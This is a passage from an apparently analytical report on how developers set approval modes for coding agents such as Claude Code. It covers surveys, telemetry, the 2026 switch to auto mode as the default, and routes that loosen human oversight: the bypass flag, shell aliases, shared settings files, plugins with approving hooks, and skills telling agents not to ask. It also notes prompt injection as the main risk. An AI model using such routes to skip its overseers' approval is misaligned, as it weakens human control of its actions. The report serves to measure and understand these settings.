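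*Survey Questions* from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, is closer to the subject. It asks how often people have used AI in "agent mode" at work in the last three months, defined as AI operating in the background, "possibly making changes without direct oversight". Because of the word "possibly", people who check everything and people who check nothing can give the same answer.

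Force Information Systems' online guide *Auto Mode* says a "2,243-developer survey" found that most developers approve prompts without reviewing them after the first ten minutes of a session, but it gives no source. The number almost certainly comes from rentierdigital's blog post *I Click "Yes" 47 Times a Day in Claude Code*, which has a section headed "2,243 Developers Agree: They Skip Everything". Those 2,243 people had liked a post on X in which a developer admitted to skipping all permission prompts.

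The claim doesn't appear to come from a survey. The 2,243 people who liked the post weren't answering a question, and some may never have used Claude Code. The blog post also contains nothing about the first ten minutes.

### Errors that a larger sample doesn't remove

A margin of error accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, so it misses the bias that arises when respondents volunteer. Suppose 10% of agent users work mainly in bypass mode, and they are three times as likely as other users to answer a survey posted in a forum about agents. They will make up about 25% of respondents, however many people reply.

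The bias could go in either direction. Forum regulars may be heavy users who are tired of prompts, or they may have joined because they worry about agents. Salerno and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may over-represent people with strong experiences or opinions about permissions. Stack Overflow's annual survey has the same problem on a larger scale. Its question on trust had 14,304 answers, enough for a margin of error of less than one percentage point, but Our World in Data cautions that frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey.

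Some respondents won't know which mode they use. In Claude Code, "I use the default" could mean that the person uses auto mode, that they use manual mode, which has the saved value `default`, or that they have never looked. The built-in default also doesn't apply everywhere. According to Anthropic, organisations with its configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, start in manual mode unless something else sets the mode. Cursor users who changed their run mode through a box that was already ticked may report their old mode in good faith.

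People also tend to give answers that sound responsible, and Stack Overflow's invitation may have encouraged this by asking readers to "help us define the new limits of responsibility". In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, so at least 24 of the 107 respondents chose the first answer but not the second. Some of them may check only the file name and consider that close attention. Even so, a researcher who offered only one of these answers would have reported either that a large majority of users were careful or that slightly less than half were.

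The same survey has a smaller discrepancy on declining attention. In one answer, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about requests, while in another, 25.2% said their attention was limited or had declined. Salerno and colleagues think even the higher figure is probably too low, because people were reporting on themselves.

They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants who could set rules in advance chose "ask" for most of them. However, people explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached. A stated preference for prompts is therefore weak evidence of careful supervision, since someone can sincerely want an agent to ask and still not examine its requests.

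A different error arises when readers take answers about company policy as evidence of personal habits. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% of respondents said their organisations either already allowed certain production changes without human review or were working to allow them within a year. This figure combines current policy with plans, and neither shows which approval mode respondents use themselves. The figure was 75% in July. Company policy seldom changes that much in a month, so part of the drop may come from different respondents or revised plans.

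### What surveys can add to product logs

Logs are better than surveys for anything people would have to remember, such as how many sessions they ran or which mode was active at each tool call. But logs don't record why someone chose a mode. One developer might use bypass mode because prompts are tedious, another because a colleague recommended it, and a third because the agent is in a temporary container.

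In the study by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. An employer's logs would not show the second difference because they cover only work.

A survey can also cover several products, while a single vendor's logs cover only its own. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 66% of agent users named Claude Code and 59% named GitHub Copilot. If both percentages have the same denominator, at least 25% use both. Someone who answers every prompt in Copilot at the office but runs Claude Code in bypass mode at home would appear cautious in one company's data and permissive in the other's.

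Surveys and logs can seem to disagree when they measure different things. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, while nearly half of the respondents in the Salerno study say they read requests carefully. These findings are compatible because a developer can read a harmless request carefully and then approve it.

An organisation with access to both sources can use its logs to correct its survey. It would ask a random sample of its developers which mode they use, then compare their answers with their logged sessions, with their consent. Suppose a fraction $d$ of the people who really use bypass mode report it, and a fraction $f$ of everyone else report it by mistake. Then

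$$\text{true share}=\frac{\text{reported share}-f}{d-f}$$

If $d$ is 70% and $f$ is 4%, a reported share of 20% corresponds to a true share of about 24%. The organisation could apply the same correction to a survey of teams that have no telemetry, if people there misreport at similar rates. That assumption is doubtful if those teams worry more about getting into trouble.

### Five questions for a comparable figure

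To produce a figure comparable with those for Claude Code and Kiro, a survey has to count interactive sessions that start in bypass mode. The questions below count these sessions over one week, as in Kiro's data.

| Question | Answers to offer | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. In the past seven days, which coding agents did you use interactively, and about how many sessions did you start in each? | A number for each product, including zero | The denominator, across products |
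| 2. How many of those sessions started in a mode that runs commands without approval from you or review by a second model? | A number for each product, with the product's own name for the mode | The share of sessions and the share of users |
| 3. Start a new session in the agent you use most, the way you normally would. Which mode does it show? | The product's modes; "it doesn't show one"; "I can't check now" | A check on what people remember |
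| 4. How did that become your starting mode? | I chose it; my employer set it; it came from a shared file or setup guide; I never changed it; I don't know | Personal choices separated from inherited settings |
| 5. Where did the sessions in question 2 run? | On a computer with my passwords or work files; in a container or virtual machine I can discard; both; I had none | How much the agent could have damaged |

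The third question works well for Claude Code because a terminal session that starts in manual mode shows "manual mode on" in its status bar. Asking people to start the agent as they normally do also identifies anyone who has saved a bypass flag in a shortcut. None of the questions contains the word "default" or asks whether the respondent is careful.

To compare the results with a vendor's figure, the researcher should calculate the session share and the user share for that vendor's product alone. The questions leave out saved allow-rules because few people could list theirs from memory, and their settings files contain the exact rules.

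Everyone who used an agent that week should answer, including people who have never noticed a prompt. The invitation should say neutrally that the survey is about how people set up their coding agents. If the survey runs again, its wording should stay the same. In 2026, Stack Overflow changed its main question on AI use from use "in your development process" to use "in your role at work". It also added agents to the question, so part of any change in the answers since 2025 could come from the new wording.

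Respondents should be drawn at random from a complete list, such as an employer's staff or a vendor's active accounts. For a user share near 20%, about 246 replies give a margin of error of 5 percentage points. If the researcher has to invite 410 people to get those replies, the answers of the other 164, or 40%, remain unknown. The limits used earlier for missing telemetry apply here too, so if the share is 20% among those who replied, the true share among all 410 could be anywhere from 12% to 52%. Sending reminders to the 164 would improve the estimate more than adding a thousand volunteers from a forum.

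## How tutorials, shared files and employers loosen settings

A developer can end up with a looser setting without comparing it with the default. They might paste a launch command from a tutorial, copy a colleague's settings file, or join a company whose administrator has already chosen the mode. Documented cases exist for most of these routes, and large studies have examined one kind of shared file, but a search found no study that measured how many users or what share of overrides came through any of these routes.

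The table describes seven routes as they work in Claude Code.

| Route | What the user sees | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Launch command from a tutorial | A warning the first time an interactive session has bypass mode enabled, then only the mode's name on screen | The starting mode in telemetry, and the saved acceptance of the warning |
| Shell alias | The same, but the user no longer types the flag | A line in the shell's startup file |
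| Copied personal settings | The file's contents, if they read it before pasting | The user's own settings file, which looks the same as one they wrote |
| Settings file in a shared project | A trust dialogue that lists the allow-rules | The file and its commit history |
| Container template | Whatever the template's author left visible | Files inside the container, which usually disappear with it |
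| Plugin or skill | The installation, but not each approval it later supplies | `hook` as the source in the decision log, or a list of tools in the skill's file |
| Employer's managed settings | Often nothing before the session starts | The managed-settings event in telemetry |

### Launch commands and aliases

In *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison (2025) told a San Francisco meetup of Claude Code enthusiasts to always use `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and then to never use it. The audience cheered only the first statement.

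Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, argued for the flag because it lets people do other things while the agent works. In one example, he started a fresh container and asked Claude Code to get a text-recognition model running on unfamiliar hardware. It took 40 minutes and three more prompts, and he had breakfast in the meantime. His argument against the flag was prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as a web page. He concluded that people should bypass approvals only in a sandbox, preferably on someone else's computer. He rejected using more AI to detect these attacks because it doesn't work every time, an objection that would also apply to classifier-reviewed modes.

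The official guidance is similar. Anthropic's documentation recommends bypass mode for "Isolated containers and VMs only" (a VM, or virtual machine, is a simulated computer), and an Anthropic engineering article calls the flag "unsafe in most situations". But a command copied from a container example also works on a laptop that stores passwords, so a tutorial that doesn't mention isolation gives quite different advice from Anthropic's.

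Users can make the choice permanent with an alias. Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI coding tools, mentions people who alias `claude` to include the flag, so that the ordinary command starts bypass mode. Someone who copies a colleague's shell configuration with this alias in it may not find out until the warning appears.

### Settings files for people to copy

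Vendors also publish settings for users to copy. Anthropic's summary of new features includes a snippet that makes auto mode the starting mode when added to the user's own settings file.

Some research papers also include settings for readers to copy. The appendix to *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* includes instructions to create a project settings file and paste in its rules, which allow every shell command inside a sandbox. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) includes the same instructions, with the same five allow rules, eleven deny rules and sandbox settings. Anyone repeating either study would run the agent with these settings because the protocol requires them.

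Claude Code also has a built-in command, which Anthropic introduced as `/less-permission-prompts`, that looks through a developer's past sessions for common read-only commands and proposes allow-rules for the project's shared file. If the developer commits those rules, colleagues inherit a list based on that developer's sessions.

Shared files can also tighten settings. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises teams to share rules through the project file. Its example blocks `curl` but lets the agent fetch pages from one documentation site.

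With a shared project file, the trust dialogue at least gives users a choice. However, Anthropic's documentation describes trust as covering the whole repository, which suggests that a rule a colleague adds later would apply without a second dialogue. Non-interactive runs of Claude Code never show the dialogue, and they skip the project's allow-rules if nobody has trusted the folder.

Project files have been unable to start bypass mode since 1 September 2026, according to Anthropic's changelog. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.252 to v2.1.258 Key Updates*, identifies the release as v2.1.257. The user's own settings, managed settings and the launch flag can still start it, so a project could include a script that launches Claude Code with the flag.

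The change was one of several that summer. In early August, Anthropic (2026) stopped project files from turning on automatic connections for Remote Control, which lets people operate a session from another device. Later that month, it stopped project files from changing where Claude Code looks for the user's own settings.

### Plugins and skills

A plugin can include a hook that approves tool calls, so someone who installs it for another purpose may also see fewer approval prompts. The user's deny and ask rules still apply. But on a machine with no managed settings and no Team or Enterprise login, another kind of add-on, which Anthropic calls a mod, can approve a call that the user's deny rule would block.

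Plugins can also appear on a computer where nobody installed them. Since September 2026, Claude Code has copied the plugins enabled on a user's claude.ai account into terminal sessions that use the same login, unless the user opts out. According to Anthropic's changelog, telemetry labels these plugins `admin-install` if an administrator installed them, so an analyst can separate the employer's choices from the user's.

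The author of a skill can list tools for the agent to use without asking. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) notes that this removes confirmation prompts in at least one major agent, and that anyone who installs the skill also gets the list. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 skills for research agents, of which 100 declare a list and 94 include a shell. Claude Code doesn't record these temporary approvals in its settings files, so a scan of those files would miss them.

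### Three employers

Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees, according to Anthropic's August announcement. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that the company's platform engineering manager, Evan Magnussen, and "most of his colleagues" use auto mode in every session. The 550 therefore measures how many people received the default rather than how many kept it.

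While manual mode was still the built-in default, this one decision could have added up to 550 people to a count of users with looser settings. Garner previously kept lists of approved commands by hand, and its engineers now follow a standard workflow that the company distributes as a plugin. Magnussen says Garner has telemetry, so it could probably count how many employees switch to another mode, but neither article gives that number.

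Employees may not be asked to approve a managed setting before it applies. Since 31 October 2026, settings that Claude Code fetches from Anthropic's servers for Team and Enterprise customers have taken effect without an approval prompt. Before then, users had to approve hooks and some other sensitive settings.

Anthropic says Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely. One of them, Chad Kunsman, told Vorwerck that he preferred auto mode to bypass mode because it protected against prompt injection, and to manual mode because it was far faster. Neither article reports how many engineers had been bypassing every check and how many had been approving each command, so it's unclear whether auto mode was looser or stricter for most of them. In Gusto's analysis, the classifier had blocked something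 in roughly 10% of sessions since mid-May.

Nuro, a self-driving technology company, considered it too dangerous to let engineers skip permissions. Before auto mode was available, the engineer Kai Zhou began building a substitute hook that sent each action to a small model. The model approved the 90% of actions that were routine and used Slack to send sensitive ones to a person. He dropped the project when auto mode arrived. If the hook had spread through the company, Nuro's logs would have shown looser approval with no change of mode.

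Anthropic chose these customers and published their accounts on the day it announced the new default. The accounts show that some employers set modes for their staff, but not how common this is.

### Coding a sample of tutorials

An audit of tutorials could show what advice is circulating. The researcher would collect the guides that a fixed list of searches returns on a given date, then have two people code each guide independently. They would record the product and version, the mode the author recommends, and any safeguard the author attaches to it. A search found no published audit of this kind.

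Searching for the flag's name isn't enough, because it also finds warnings. Morph's guide, for example, has the flag in its title but "5 Safer Setups" in its subtitle. Willison's talk should be classified as recommending bypass mode in a sandbox, but a coder who read only the first few slides would record no safeguard.

They should also test any settings the guide provides. Ishikawa's example puts `defaultMode` at the top level of the file, while Anthropic's snippet puts it inside the `permissions` block. A reader who pastes a misplaced setting may believe they have changed the mode when they haven't.

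Cohen's kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of guides on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 85 of 100 guides and chance would give 60, $\kappa$ is about 0.63.

Sanko and Tian (2026) took a similar approach in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, using 1.53 million English-language skills from public repositories. They searched for phrases about oversight, such as "without asking", and classified each passage by whether it instructed the agent, whether it loosened or tightened human control, and under what conditions. Sanko labelled or reviewed 2,097 passages, and a language model independently labelled 1,000 of them. A second model-based classifier then labelled the rest.

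The conditions were the hardest part to code. In the first round, the two coders had a kappa of 0.67 on the main label but only 0.17 on whether the author had limited the instruction to certain situations. After Sanko and Tian rewrote the coding rules, the kappas on a new set of passages were 0.82 and 0.85 respectively. Coders of tutorials would probably have the same trouble with stated safeguards, so they should practise on a separate sample first.

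An estimated 5.8% of the skills, or about 88,000, had at least one instruction that loosened oversight, and 70.1% of these instructions applied unconditionally. The true share is probably higher, because the search phrases found only about a third of the loosening instructions in a test sample, though that estimate has a wide margin of error. Among the passages that matched the phrases, 13.3% loosened oversight and 36.4% tightened it.

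However, the 5.8% is not a share of overrides. About a third of the loosening instructions, the largest group, told the agent to use options such as `--yes`, which answer another program's questions in advance but don't change the agent's own approval setting. Sanko and Tian also measured what the skills contain, not whether agents obey them or how many people use them.

A better check would use two human coders, as Yan (2026) did in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*. A language model first classified security rules from `CLAUDE.md` files, which hold a project's plain-language instructions for Claude Code. Two security practitioners then coded the same 180 passages independently, without seeing the model's answers.

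Yan found that Claude Code had a built-in control for only about 4–16% of the security rules, depending on how strictly a match was defined. A permission rule can enforce "never run `npm publish`", but "never put customer secrets in logs" depends on the model's judgement. Coders should therefore also record whether a tutorial's safeguard is an actual setting or only an instruction to the model.

### Tracing copied rules

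Identical rule lists in different repositories can show that a configuration has spread. Hashes will find exact copies once the researcher has sorted the rules and standardised their spelling. For edited copies, the Jaccard similarity gives the share of rules that two lists, $A$ and $B$, have in common:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If one list has 10 rules, the other has 12, and they share 9, the similarity is 9/13, or 0.69.

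Unusual rules are better evidence of copying than common ones. UpGuard found `git add` in about a third of the files it examined, so two lists that share it may well be independent. The lists in the two social science papers both allow `MultiEdit`, which Anthropic's documentation describes as a legacy tool, and both deny `fetch`, a much less common download command than `curl`. These lists almost certainly have a common source. But if the same researchers wrote both papers, the match shows that they reused their own file, not that it spread to anyone else.

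A search found no study that has traced permission lists this way, but several have traced skills. In *GitSkills* (2026), the dataset behind Sanko and Tian's study, 50.5% of the files are exact copies of another file. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) also looks for modified copies, which comparing hashes would miss. A few large repositories can skew such counts. In *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), one repository supplied 12.9% of the skills even after the researchers removed exact duplicates.

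People often leave copied skills unchanged. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) compared skills from a public registry with the copies in software projects. It found that 53% of the reused skills were never modified, according to Seddik's *Skill Constellations* (2026). Sanko and Tian found that at least 92% of edited copies kept the original's oversight instructions unchanged.

Looser skills were not copied more often than others, however. Sanko and Tian found loosening instructions in 5.8% of distinct skills and 5.4% of all copies. Just 100 groups of near-identical skills accounted for 23% of the copies that contained such an instruction. Changing the original skill in each group would help new users but might do little for existing ones, since Seddik found that only 20.9% of copies picked up a later edit to the original.

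Seddik also tested how well commit dates identify the source of a copy. The method reconstructed 2.19 million instances of a repository acquiring a skill. In 1,534 cases, an installation program had recorded the skill's actual source. The method identified that source in only 26.7% of them, and its errors usually consisted of picking a large catalogue instead. Researchers tracing permission lists would have the same difficulty. They could often show that a list was copied, but not which tutorial or project it came from.

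### Comparing users before and after a guide

To find out whether advice changes behaviour, a researcher needs to know what people did before they read it. A company could send an internal guide to auto mode to a random half of its teams, then send it to the rest a month later. Suppose the share of sessions starting in auto mode rises from 20% to 35% in the first group, and from 21% to 28% in the group still waiting. The estimated effect is

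$$(35-20)-(28-21)=8\text{ percentage points}$$

Without the second group, the company would have credited the guide with all 15 points. A search found no published comparison of this kind for internal or public guides.

A researcher can't choose who reads a public guide. Many readers look up the bypass flag because they have already decided to use it, so they would differ from other users even if the guide had no effect. The crowd that cheered Willison's first statement probably included people who were using the flag before he spoke. Gusto's engineers were also moving towards bypass mode before their employer acted. In cases like these, the advice may come after people have adopted the practice and not be the cause of it.

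Product changes can also coincide with a guide's publication. Between 14 August and 1 September 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers, let users switch to it from permission prompts with one key, and stopped project files from starting bypass mode. A simple before-and-after comparison for a guide published in those weeks would mix the guide's effect with the effects of all three changes.

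Counting tutorials doesn't measure how many people they reach, because a hundred guides may reach fewer people than one popular talk. Public signs of popularity aren't reliable either. Seddik found almost no relationship between a repository's GitHub stars and how often other people copied its skills.

Employers' settings are the easiest of these influences to measure. If an organisation has turned on the detailed version of Claude Code's managed-settings event, its logs contain the starting mode the administrator imposed and any later switches, so it can count how many employees began in that mode and how many left it. To estimate how many would have chosen the mode themselves, the organisation would have to leave a random group of teams without the managed setting and see what they pick.

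## How fast looser settings spread, and what a changed default reveals

A search found one published growth rate for looser approval settings. Anthropic reported in August that 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands as of June 2026, and that "that share" was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every 5 weeks. The grammar suggests that "that share" means the 49.5%, but it could also mean the share of users with unlimited rules or with interpreter rules, which are given in an aside between the two statements. It can't mean the figures for bypass mode or "don't ask again", which come later in the text.

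Anthropic doesn't give the period over which it measured the growth. If it compared two dates five weeks apart, the result shows how much the share rose but not whether the rise was speeding up or slowing down.

### Extrapolating from June 2026

The simplest forecast adds one point a week to 49.5%. It fails within a year, because the share would pass 100% in the fifty-first week. A logistic curve avoids this by slowing down as fewer people remain who haven't written a rule:

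$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\,e^{-rt}}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting share, $t$ is the number of weeks and $r$ sets the speed. The slope of the curve at the start is $r\,p_0(1-p_0)$. To match one point a week from 49.5%, $r$ has to be about 0.04.

This curve assumes that everyone eventually writes a rule, which is unlikely. Some people use the agent only to ask questions about code, and others prefer to approve each command. The last column of the table therefore shows a logistic curve with the same starting slope and an illustrative ceiling of 70%.

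| Weeks after the June figure | Straight line | Logistic curve | Logistic curve with a 70% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54.5% | 54.5% | 54.1% |
| 10 | 59.5% | 59.4% | 58.0% |
| 26 | 75.5% | 73.5% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 87.9% | 69.1% |

The first two forecasts are almost the same for half a year, and rounding in the published rate matters more than the choice between them over that time. "Roughly 5 points" could mean anything from 4.5 to 5.5, which puts the straight-line forecast between 73% and 78% after 26 weeks. The ceiling makes a bigger difference, and it can't be estimated from a single growth rate.

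Anthropic could test the curves against its own past data. The straight line reaches zero 49.5 weeks before June, where the logistic curve without a ceiling gives about 12%. Future data would be less useful, because the default changed in August, about two months after the June figure. None of the three forecasts is a good guide to the share in December.

### How new users hide growth

A total can fall while every group of users loosens its settings, if the mix of users changes. With $w$ as the fraction of sessions that new users run, the total share of auto-approved sessions is

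$$\text{total share}=w\,p_{\text{new}}+(1-w)\,p_{\text{experienced}}$$

The table uses round numbers close to those in Anthropic's February study.

| Situation | Sessions run by new users | Auto-approved by new users | Auto-approved by experienced users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 50% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Many new users arrive | 75% | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| Many arrive, and both groups loosen | 75% | 23% | 43% | 28% |

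In the last row, both groups' auto-approve rates are 3 points higher than at the start, but the overall rate is 2 points lower because the mix of groups changed. Keeping the original weights removes this effect and gives 33% instead of 28%. A report should include both numbers. The 28% is the share of sessions that ran on auto-approve, while the 33%, up from 30% at the start, shows that habits changed.

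The same problem affects the published growth rate. Suppose 495 of 1,000 active users (49.5%) have an allow-rule, and 100 new users join over five weeks, 20 of whom write one. For the overall share to reach 54.5%, about 580 of the original 1,000 must have a rule by then. The share among the original users would have risen by 8.5 points, compared with 5 points overall.

Users who leave can have the opposite effect. If nobody joined and 92 users without a rule stopped using Claude Code, the share would rise to 54.5% (495 of 908) without anyone writing a new rule. Anthropic hasn't published how many users joined or left during the period, so the 5 points could overstate or understate the change in people's habits.

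### Following people who joined together

Analysts usually deal with a changing mix of users by grouping them into cohorts that joined in the same period and following each cohort as its tenure (time since joining) increases. The table below uses invented figures to show the share of sessions on auto-approve for three cohorts.

| Joined in | First month | Third month | Fifth month |
|---|---|---|---|
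| January | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| March | 23% | 28% | |
| May | 26% | | |

Each cohort's settings loosen over time, and each new cohort starts looser than the one before, but this table can't show why. Experience might add 5 points every two months, and each new cohort might start 3 points higher than the last because different people are joining. Or experience might add only 2 points, while something that affects everyone, such as better models, adds 3 points every two months. Both explanations produce exactly these numbers because a user's joining date and tenure together determine the calendar date.

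If a vendor changes the default for some customers before other, similar customers, the staggered timing can help separate the effects of calendar time from those of users' experience with the agent.

Cohorts also lose members, and the people who quit may differ from those who stay. Imagine 100 people who joined in January, 20 of whom start most sessions in bypass mode. By June, two of those 20 and 40 of the other 80 have stopped using the product. The share of bypass users has risen from 20% to 31% (18 of the remaining 58), although nobody changed their settings. Comparing the same 58 people in January and June would show no change. The analyst should also report how many people quit from each group, since some may have left because of the approval settings.

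### How auto mode became the default

Auto mode began as an optional research preview for Team customers, which Anthropic announced in *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026. The announcement called the default at the time, which asked for approval of every file write and shell command, "purposefully conservative". At that point, Anthropic recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. By September, it listed no isolation requirement and described a sandbox or container as extra protection.

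Other customers got auto mode at different times. Anthropic added it to the Pro plan in the week of 18 May. In early June, Anthropic extended it to Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry, cloud services through which companies use Claude models, but users had to set an environment variable to get it (Anthropic, 2026). Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026) reports that a July release removed that requirement.

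On 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, citing tests in which the classifier caught more dangerous commands than people did. *PSA* (Hall, 2026), a notice on the technology site 9to5Mac, confirmed that the change took effect on 14 August.

After the default changed, users who had never set a starting mode began new sessions in auto mode and saw a notice about it the first time. Users with a different mode in their own settings file kept it, but Claude Code could show them a single prompt offering to switch. According to Anthropic, the prompt appeared only if no other settings file set a starting mode, and declining it left the setting unchanged. A mode that an administrator had set also stayed in place.

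In its August announcement, Anthropic planned to extend the default to Enterprise, its API and the cloud services within about a month, but this took seven weeks. The default changed on 25 September for interactive sessions that used third-party providers or had telemetry switched off, and on 28 September for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) identifies the 28 September release as v2.1.283.

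| Customers | Auto mode available | No charge for the classifier | Auto mode the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team plan | March | 7 August | 14 August |
| Pro plan | 18–22 May | 7 August | 14 August |
| Enterprise plan and Claude API | Planned for days after the Team launch | 19 September | 28 September |
| Cloud services | 1–5 June, with an environment variable | 19 September | 25 September |

In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic said it would extend the change beyond coding the following week, making auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before their organisations switched.

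### Why the series breaks in August

For subscribers on the Pro, Max and Team plans, the same behaviour counts differently before and after 14 August.

| Mode the user works in | Before 14 August | From 14 August |
|---|---|---|
| Manual mode | Keeps the default | Tightens it |
| Auto mode | Loosens it | Keeps the default |
| Bypass mode | Loosens it | Loosens it |

The share of users who loosen the default would therefore drop sharply in August, because everyone who had chosen auto mode would no longer be counted as loosening it. At the same time, the number of people working without prompts would rise by a large amount. The share who keep the default could stay level even if almost everyone in that group changed modes.

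Splitting the chart at the date of the change prevents false comparisons but discards the information the change provides. Reporting the share of users, sessions or tool calls in each named mode is better, because the modes' definitions stay the same. A query that counts `default`, Anthropic's label for manual mode, as "kept the default" has been wrong for subscribers since August.

The allow-rule series has a less obvious break. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules but doesn't delete them, so a count of files would still include them, even for someone who never leaves auto mode.

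People in auto mode also see fewer prompts, so they have less reason to write a rule or click "don't ask again". Growth in both figures would probably slow after August even if no one became more cautious. On a chart, this slowdown could easily be mistaken for the bend in a logistic curve.

### Comparing plans that switched on different dates

From 14 August to 25 September, a new Claude Code terminal session with no saved setting started in auto mode on a Pro plan and in manual mode on an Enterprise plan. Anthropic could use the Enterprise group to estimate what would have happened to the Pro group without the change in default.

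The weeks to compare depend on when other changes happened. A baseline in the last week of July comes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and before the August announcement. A second measurement in the week of 7 September allows more than three weeks for habits to settle, and comes before the release of Opus 5.5 on 22 September and before Enterprise customers got the classifier free. The table shows invented results, with each user assigned to the mode in which most of their tool calls ran.

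| Main mode | Subscribers, July | Subscribers, September | Enterprise and API, July | Enterprise and API, September | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | 20% | 72% | 15% | 19% | +48 points |
| Manual | 55% | 8% | 70% | 67% | −44 points |
| Bypass | 25% | 20% | 15% | 14% | −4 points |

The last column uses the same subtraction as the test of an internal guide. For auto mode, the subtraction is 52 minus 4. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same number of points. Weekly data from before the announcement can show whether the groups had been moving in parallel, but even a good match wouldn't guarantee that they would have continued to.

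Totals like these don't show whether people moved in opposite directions. Following 1,000 subscribers who were active in both months might produce the table below, which has the same totals.

| Main mode in July | Auto in September | Manual in September | Bypass in September | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | 190 | 5 | 5 | 200 |
| Manual | 460 | 65 | 25 | 550 |
| Bypass | 70 | 10 | 170 | 250 |
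| Total | 720 | 80 | 200 | 1,000 |

Bypass mode lost 50 users overall, but 30 people moved into it. Some might have found that auto mode blocked too much of their work, and others might have moved anyway. Of the 65 people in manual mode after the change, some had a pinned default and never experienced the change. The others started in auto mode and returned to manual, and only they should count as having opted back.

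Some sessions start in manual mode for technical reasons, which can look like the user opted back. This happened in some first sessions because the program hadn't yet received its feature flags, the switches that Anthropic controls from its servers. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists a related fault, fixed in v2.1.251, that made the first launch on a fresh installation start in manual mode. Sessions also start in manual mode if the chosen model doesn't support auto mode. Excluding each user's first session and any session with an unsupported model removes most of these cases.

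A user who switches from auto mode to plan mode may return to auto mode when approving the plan, since one of the options is "Yes, and use auto mode". Classifying users by the mode in which most of their tool calls ran, rather than counting every switch, avoids treating this temporary change as a rejection of auto mode.

Users received the new default at different times because it required v2.1.228 on macOS and Linux, and v2.1.233 on native Windows. People who updated late kept manual mode for longer. Comparing users who updated with those who didn't would bias the result, because people who update quickly may also be keener on new features. Grouping users by the date their plan switched avoids this bias, but it will understate the effect on those who received the new default.

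The October comparison is less reliable. All the plans had switched by then, so Enterprise users can only be compared with subscribers who had switched earlier. If late updates were still raising subscribers' use of auto mode by 5 points, a 50-point rise among Enterprise users would appear as an effect of 45 points.

### Other changes in the same weeks

Price is the hardest influence to remove. Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the classifier on 7 August, a week before the default changed, while Enterprise and API customers waited until 19 September. The September measurement therefore combines the effects of a new default and a lower price. Daily figures for 7–13 August could show how many subscribers chose auto mode once it cost no extra, but the announcement, also made on 7 August, may itself have persuaded some of them.

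The announcement also reached the comparison group. Enterprise administrators could immediately make auto mode the default through managed settings, and others may have pinned manual mode in anticipation. If many administrators chose auto mode early, the comparison group would already show part of the effect, and the estimate would be too low. The analysis should exclude organisations in both groups whose managed settings fixed a starting mode before August, and report administrators' later changes separately from individuals' changes.

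New models can change how much supervision people want, because approving each step is more tedious when a model can work for hours. If everyone gets a model on the same day, the comparison group removes its effect as long as both groups respond alike. But on 22 September, Anthropic changed the default model for only some users, moving the Pro and Team Standard plans from Sonnet to the larger Opus, which was already the default on other plans. On 28 September, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was released and auto mode became the default for Enterprise and API users. A simple before-and-after comparison for those users can't separate the effect of the auto mode default from that of the new model.

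Anthropic was also encouraging people to switch to auto mode through two product features that did not change the default. From 23 September, the `/insights` command, which analyses a user's recent sessions, estimated how many permission prompts auto mode could have handled. The prompts themselves already included an option to approve the command and switch the session to auto mode.

Public discussion may also have had an effect. In the week before the September change, according to Aleinikov, a post called "Plan mode is dead" reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and drew nearly 500 comments. Aleinikov then recommended auto mode with deny and ask rules and a sandbox for most work.

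The October change in the Claude apps is even harder to study, because Enterprise users would be the natural comparison group, but their own product changed at almost the same time. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* announced the September merger of the company's office agent with its chatbot on the Pro and Max plans. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026) announced the same merger for Enterprise customers on 23 October, days before auto mode was due to become the default in the apps on the other plans.

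Even millions of sessions wouldn't solve these problems, because the comparison has only a few groups of plans, and anything that affected one of them during those six weeks could account for part of the difference. Randomly chosen accounts would be a much better comparison group. For example, Anthropic could have used its feature flags to keep a random 5% of subscribers in manual mode for two months. A search found no published results from such a trial.

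### Inertia or agreement

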